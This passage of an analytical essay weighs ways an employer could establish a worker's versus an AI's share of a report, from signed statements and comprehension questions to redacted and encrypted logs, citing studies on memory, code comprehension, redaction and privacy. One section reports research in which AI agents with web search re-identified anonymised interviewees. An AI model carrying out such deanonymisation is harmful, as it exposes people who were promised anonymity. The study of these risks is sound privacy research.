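Even honest people get these statements wrong. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of 40 short ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants tried to remember where each idea had come from. They were right 92% of the time when they had done everything alone, but only 38% of the time when the idea had come from working with the chatbot and they had written the sentence themselves. In the latter case, they still rated their confidence at 80 out of 100.

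If the analyst wrote up ten of the assistant's ideas in her own words, she might therefore credit it with only about four of them a week later. She could also credit it with ideas that were hers. When people had the idea and the chatbot helped with the sentence, they credited the chatbot with the idea about a third of the time. She would probably remember the main point of a client report better than one of 40 quick ideas, but she could easily mix up smaller points.

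The obvious remedy is to fill in the statement while working and to make its questions specific. "Did you use AI?" is too vague, but "Who chose the comparison, who drafted each section, and who checked the figures?" would take a few minutes to answer and cover most of what the employer wants to know. Some universities also ask for an appendix of prompts and outputs, which turns the statement into a log.

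### Questions about the finished work

An employer could instead ask the analyst about the report after she hands it in. This assumes that people can explain their own work but will struggle to explain work they didn't do. Experiments with programmers suggest this is only partly true.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers write one short piece of code themselves and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted four errors in each, and five in a third piece that the participants had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the code they had made with the chatbot and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. The first two figures are averages of 3.5 and 3.2 errors out of four, a difference too small to show whether someone wrote a piece of code alone or with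 a chatbot.

Some questions are much better than others at showing contribution. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. One group used an agent that edited their files, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the code themselves. Both groups then answered questions about their own code.

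| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in your code? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would get half of the first type of question right, so the agent users barely recognised their own code. Each student answered three of these questions. If an employer flagged anyone who missed at least one, and the answers were independent, it would catch 79% of the agent users and wrongly flag 12% of the people who wrote their code themselves. Those rates are a little better than Mehta and colleagues' best keystroke detector achieved on reworded answers, and the employer wouldn't have to log anyone's typing. But the students answered straight after finishing, and many more of those who wrote their code themselves would fail after a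 month.

Answers to the third question showed that the agent users understood how their game behaved about as well as the others did. An employer may care more about that understanding than about whether they recognise the wording.

People can also prepare for interviews about their work. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) describes teachers who usually hide a student's code during an interview because clever cheaters can learn copied code quickly. Mistaking honest work for copying is at least as serious as missing a cheat. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain them. Those students worked before ChatGPT existed, so a firm that treated a poor explanation as proof of copying would accuse many honest people.

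Sarne and colleagues score understanding and authorship separately. In an operating systems course that allowed AI, their software examined 247 students in typed 16-minute sessions, asking each student three questions about particular lines of their code. Each session cost at most $1.37. One student's code looked strongly machine-made, but the student explained it step by step and scored 92, and the system recorded authorship as established. Another student couldn't explain a command in their script and said they hadn't written that line. The system gave that student 69 and referred the case to staff, but its authorship assessment did not affect the grade.

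The scores seem to measure something real, since they correlated with students' grades across their degree (0.42) and not with the quality of the code (-0.07). But a student's scores in two different examinations correlated at only 0.31, so a single short session is weak evidence about one person. Students who typed more also scored higher. Some of them probably knew more, but people who explain things well may also score higher than colleagues who did equally good work.

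### Drafts that the worker keeps

The analyst could save her own notes, drafts and chat history, and show them only if someone doubted her. Zindulka and colleagues mention HaLLMark, a tool that records a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. With such a record, she could show her manager the two drafts she rejected and her reasons, and leave out the message asking what "deferred revenue" meant. Holding the records herself would keep her working process private by default, as the curtain did for workers in Bernstein's factory.

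The weakness is that she chooses what to show, and could ask an AI to write a convincing rough draft afterwards. To limit this, her computer could send the employer a hash of the day's draft each evening, a digital fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the text. If a dispute arose, she would hand over the draft and the employer would hash it again. Matching hashes would show that the draft existed on that date and had not changed since, but not that she wrote it.

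In most American states, a firm can read drafts stored on a work computer whenever it likes, so letting workers hold their own drafts there is less intrusive only if the firm agrees not to read them.

### Taking things out of a log

An employer that wants evidence from a source other than the worker can log what the AI produced and leave out the worker's own words, as the Soei ledger does. Leaving anything out of a log makes some later analysis impossible.

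| Step | What it hides | What the firm can no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only permitted fields | Anything not on the list | Answers to questions nobody thought of beforehand |
| Replace secrets with placeholders | Passwords, access keys, names | Which account or client was involved |
| Hash file paths | Names of files and folders | What kind of work it was |
| Drop message text | Prompts and replies | What the person asked for, rejected or decided |
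| Shorten retention | Older activity | What happened in cases that someone disputes late |
| Report by team | Individual figures | Who did what |

It is much safer to list the fields to keep than the fields to remove. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested both approaches on 240 runs of simulated agents that handled made-up customers' records. One removal method blanked out anything that looked like an email address or account key, and another deleted listed fields such as the owner's ID. After either method, an attacker's program could still identify the right customer in more than 220 runs, often from an encoded address in a notification, while the engineers' diagnostic program could no longer detect any of the 60 faults in which an agent had used the wrong customer's data.

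Recording the answer to a question without the data behind it worked better. The log would show that none of the records belonged to the requested customer, without naming anyone. The attacker's program then identified no customers by name or address. The original diagnostic program could still repair every fault, but a second, independently written program lost three of 42 repairs.

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) shows how to replace secrets without making a transcript useless. The program runs on the user's computer and rewrites what the agent sends to the AI company. It would replace the path of layoff_bob.pdf, in a client's "legal" folder, with a placeholder that still shows "legal" and ".pdf". It replaces a password with a fake one in the same format, and restores the real values only when a command has to run locally.

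With SlotGuard, none of 852 credentials leaked in tests with planted secrets. Agents completed between 89.5% and 100% of their tasks using its transcripts, depending on the model, compared with 2.5% using transcripts with crude redaction. Xia and Park say that SlotGuard does not fully anonymise transcripts. It protects the analyst from the AI company, but not from her employer unless the employer agrees to store only the rewritten version. Even that version would include her questions, such as "What does deferred revenue mean?", because they contain no secret that the program looks for.

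If a firm simply hashes its employees' names, anyone with the staff list can quickly hash all 1,000 names and see which one matches. SlotGuard prevents this by mixing a secret key into each code and changing the key every session. But then nobody can match codes between sessions, so the log can't link a session in which the analyst planned her report to a later one in which the plan was carried out. Short retention also breaks links between sessions. A firm that deleted its logs after a week would have lost the earlier session in at least half of the linked pairs that Khan and Kumar K S found.

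In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. They deleted what people and tools had written, replaced the names of users and projects with pseudonyms, and kept the character counts, token counts and times. These records are enough for their purpose of helping engineers run AI models more efficiently. They show, for example, that agents made an average of 10.8 tool calls per request.

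A log that recorded the length of each message but not its text would be nearly useless for judging contribution. "Go with the first option" would appear as 24 characters, while a client's letter that an analyst pasted in without reading would appear as 3,000 and look like much more work.

### Removing names doesn't make people anonymous

A log like TraceLab's still contains times, which can be enough to identify someone. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *The Third-Party Access Effect*, examined the e-book logs of 752 Japanese secondary school pupils after replacing their names with pseudonyms. Someone who knew four one-minute periods when a pupil had been reading could single out that pupil 91.3% of the time. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) also found that the times when people open apps are enough to re-identify many of them.

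Rounding the times to whole days protected almost all the pupils. It didn't fully protect a university class of 51, because some students read on unusual combinations of days. An office team is usually smaller than that, and colleagues know when the others were working. Rounding also means the firm can't tell whether the analyst corrected the code before or after she sent the report.

Counts can identify people too. In Xu and colleagues' test, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever kind of redaction was applied. Deleting seven counters stopped this, and the original program still repaired every fault.

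Removing names from a log that keeps people's words protects their identities much less than one might expect. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary AI agents with web search on the interviews about AI at work that Anthropic published. The agents linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. According to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an agent does this by picking out details such as methods and equipment, searching for matching publications, and ruling out people whose role or dates don't fit.

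In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people, so that they could check every answer. The best AI systems identified the person behind nearly half of these. In a sample of interviews that could be re-identified, at least one system still succeeded on 85.3% after software had masked the names of people, places and organisations. These people had public web pages, which makes them easier to find than an ordinary analyst. But someone inside the analyst's firm wouldn't need the web. If only one of 20 analysts has a client with a new competitor in the north, that person could identify her from a single prompt about the competitor.

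### Local totals and team reports

A program on the analyst's computer could compare her finished script with what the agent wrote, send the employer only the result, such as "the agent wrote 60 of 100 lines", and discard everything else. The employer would learn the AI's share without seeing her prompts. But the employer couldn't recalculate the figure later under a different rule for counting the lines she edited, and would have to trust the program.

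Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Messy Middle*, propose a more detailed record of this kind. Each entry has a session number, a hashed ID for the developer, the tool and task, the model, the tokens and cost, the number of retries, and the outcome of the work, but no field for the prompt. Their prototype runs on the developer's machine, reads the files that coding agents already save there, and sends no prompt text to an outside collector.

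Over 93 days, the prototype found 6,775 requests to AI models. Only 91 of them went through a gateway, the server through which a firm can route its AI traffic, because the others ran on subscription accounts that bypassed it. Logging only at the gateway would have missed 98.7% of the requests. This was one small deployment, but it shows that logging that doesn't run on people's computers can miss nearly all AI requests.

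An entry like this would include the analyst's failed attempts, which a count of finished lines leaves out, but it wouldn't explain them. Hou and colleagues describe a case for coaching in which a senior engineer fixes a bug in two or three requests and a junior one needs nine, with three abandoned attempts. The analyst abandoned two drafts because they answered the wrong question, but this log would make her look like the junior engineer.

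They recommend that people opt in and can withdraw, that reports to managers cover groups above a minimum size, and that nobody use the figures to rank individuals. These are good rules, but they also stop the firm from using the log to set her bonus. Team reports can still reveal one person's figure. If one report gives an average of 60% AI-written code for five analysts, and another gives 55% for the four who work full-time, the fifth analyst's share must be 5 × 60 − 4 × 55, or 80%.

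### Full logs that stay closed

The most intrusive alternative is to record everything but open the log only in a dispute. The firm could encrypt it, give one key to a manager and another to a staff representative, and delete it once the client can no longer complain. A log of typing and the screen could help with all three questions, and in most cases nobody would read it.

The log would still exist, so a court could order the firm to hand it over, and a mistake like Meta's could make it visible to everyone. People may also behave as if someone were reading it. Ito and colleagues asked 19 Japanese students how they would react if outside researchers could see their study logs. Five said they would change what they did, and one expected to take fewer notes to avoid showing a lack of knowledge. None said they would change their behaviour if the logs used pseudonyms, but five became less willing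 to share their data after hearing how easily someone could re-identify them. The survey was small and the situation hypothetical, but a firm that promises anonymity probably can't count on people to keep believing it.

### The options compared

The table shows whether each option helps with the question of typing, origin or contribution. The effects on behaviour are mostly inferred from related studies, because nobody has compared these options in an office.

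| Option | Helps to show | What it exposes | Likely effect on behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Origin, contribution | What the worker writes | Little, though people may hide AI use | Omissions and faulty memory |
| Questions afterwards | Contribution | Gaps in knowledge | A reason to understand the work | People can prepare, and honest people can do badly |
| Drafts the worker keeps | Origin, contribution | What the worker chooses to show | Little | The worker can select or invent them |
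| Log of AI output, no prompts | Origin | Files, times, amount of AI use | Some AI use moves elsewhere | Leaves out decisions and other tools |
| Local totals | Origin, as a share | One figure per person or team | People may aim for the figure | Nobody can check it later |
| Full log, opened in a dispute | All three | Potentially everything | People may hide mistakes and questions | The log can leak or find new uses |

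Consider again the afternoon on which the analyst rejected two of the assistant's drafts and pasted in the third unchanged.

A log of AI output would show her employer that the assistant wrote the whole report and all the corrected code. If a client asks which parts an AI wrote, the firm can answer correctly from this log without reading any prompts. But if the firm uses the same log to decide her bonus, she will appear to have contributed nothing. A colleague who had pasted in the first draft without reading it would have an identical record.

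Her manager could tell the two of them apart by asking each why they compared these two quarters, what was wrong with the earlier drafts, and how they knew the sales figure was too high. She could answer in ten minutes. Her colleague might have used a chatbot to prepare for the first question, but he would have to invent the rejected drafts, and the manager could ask to see them.
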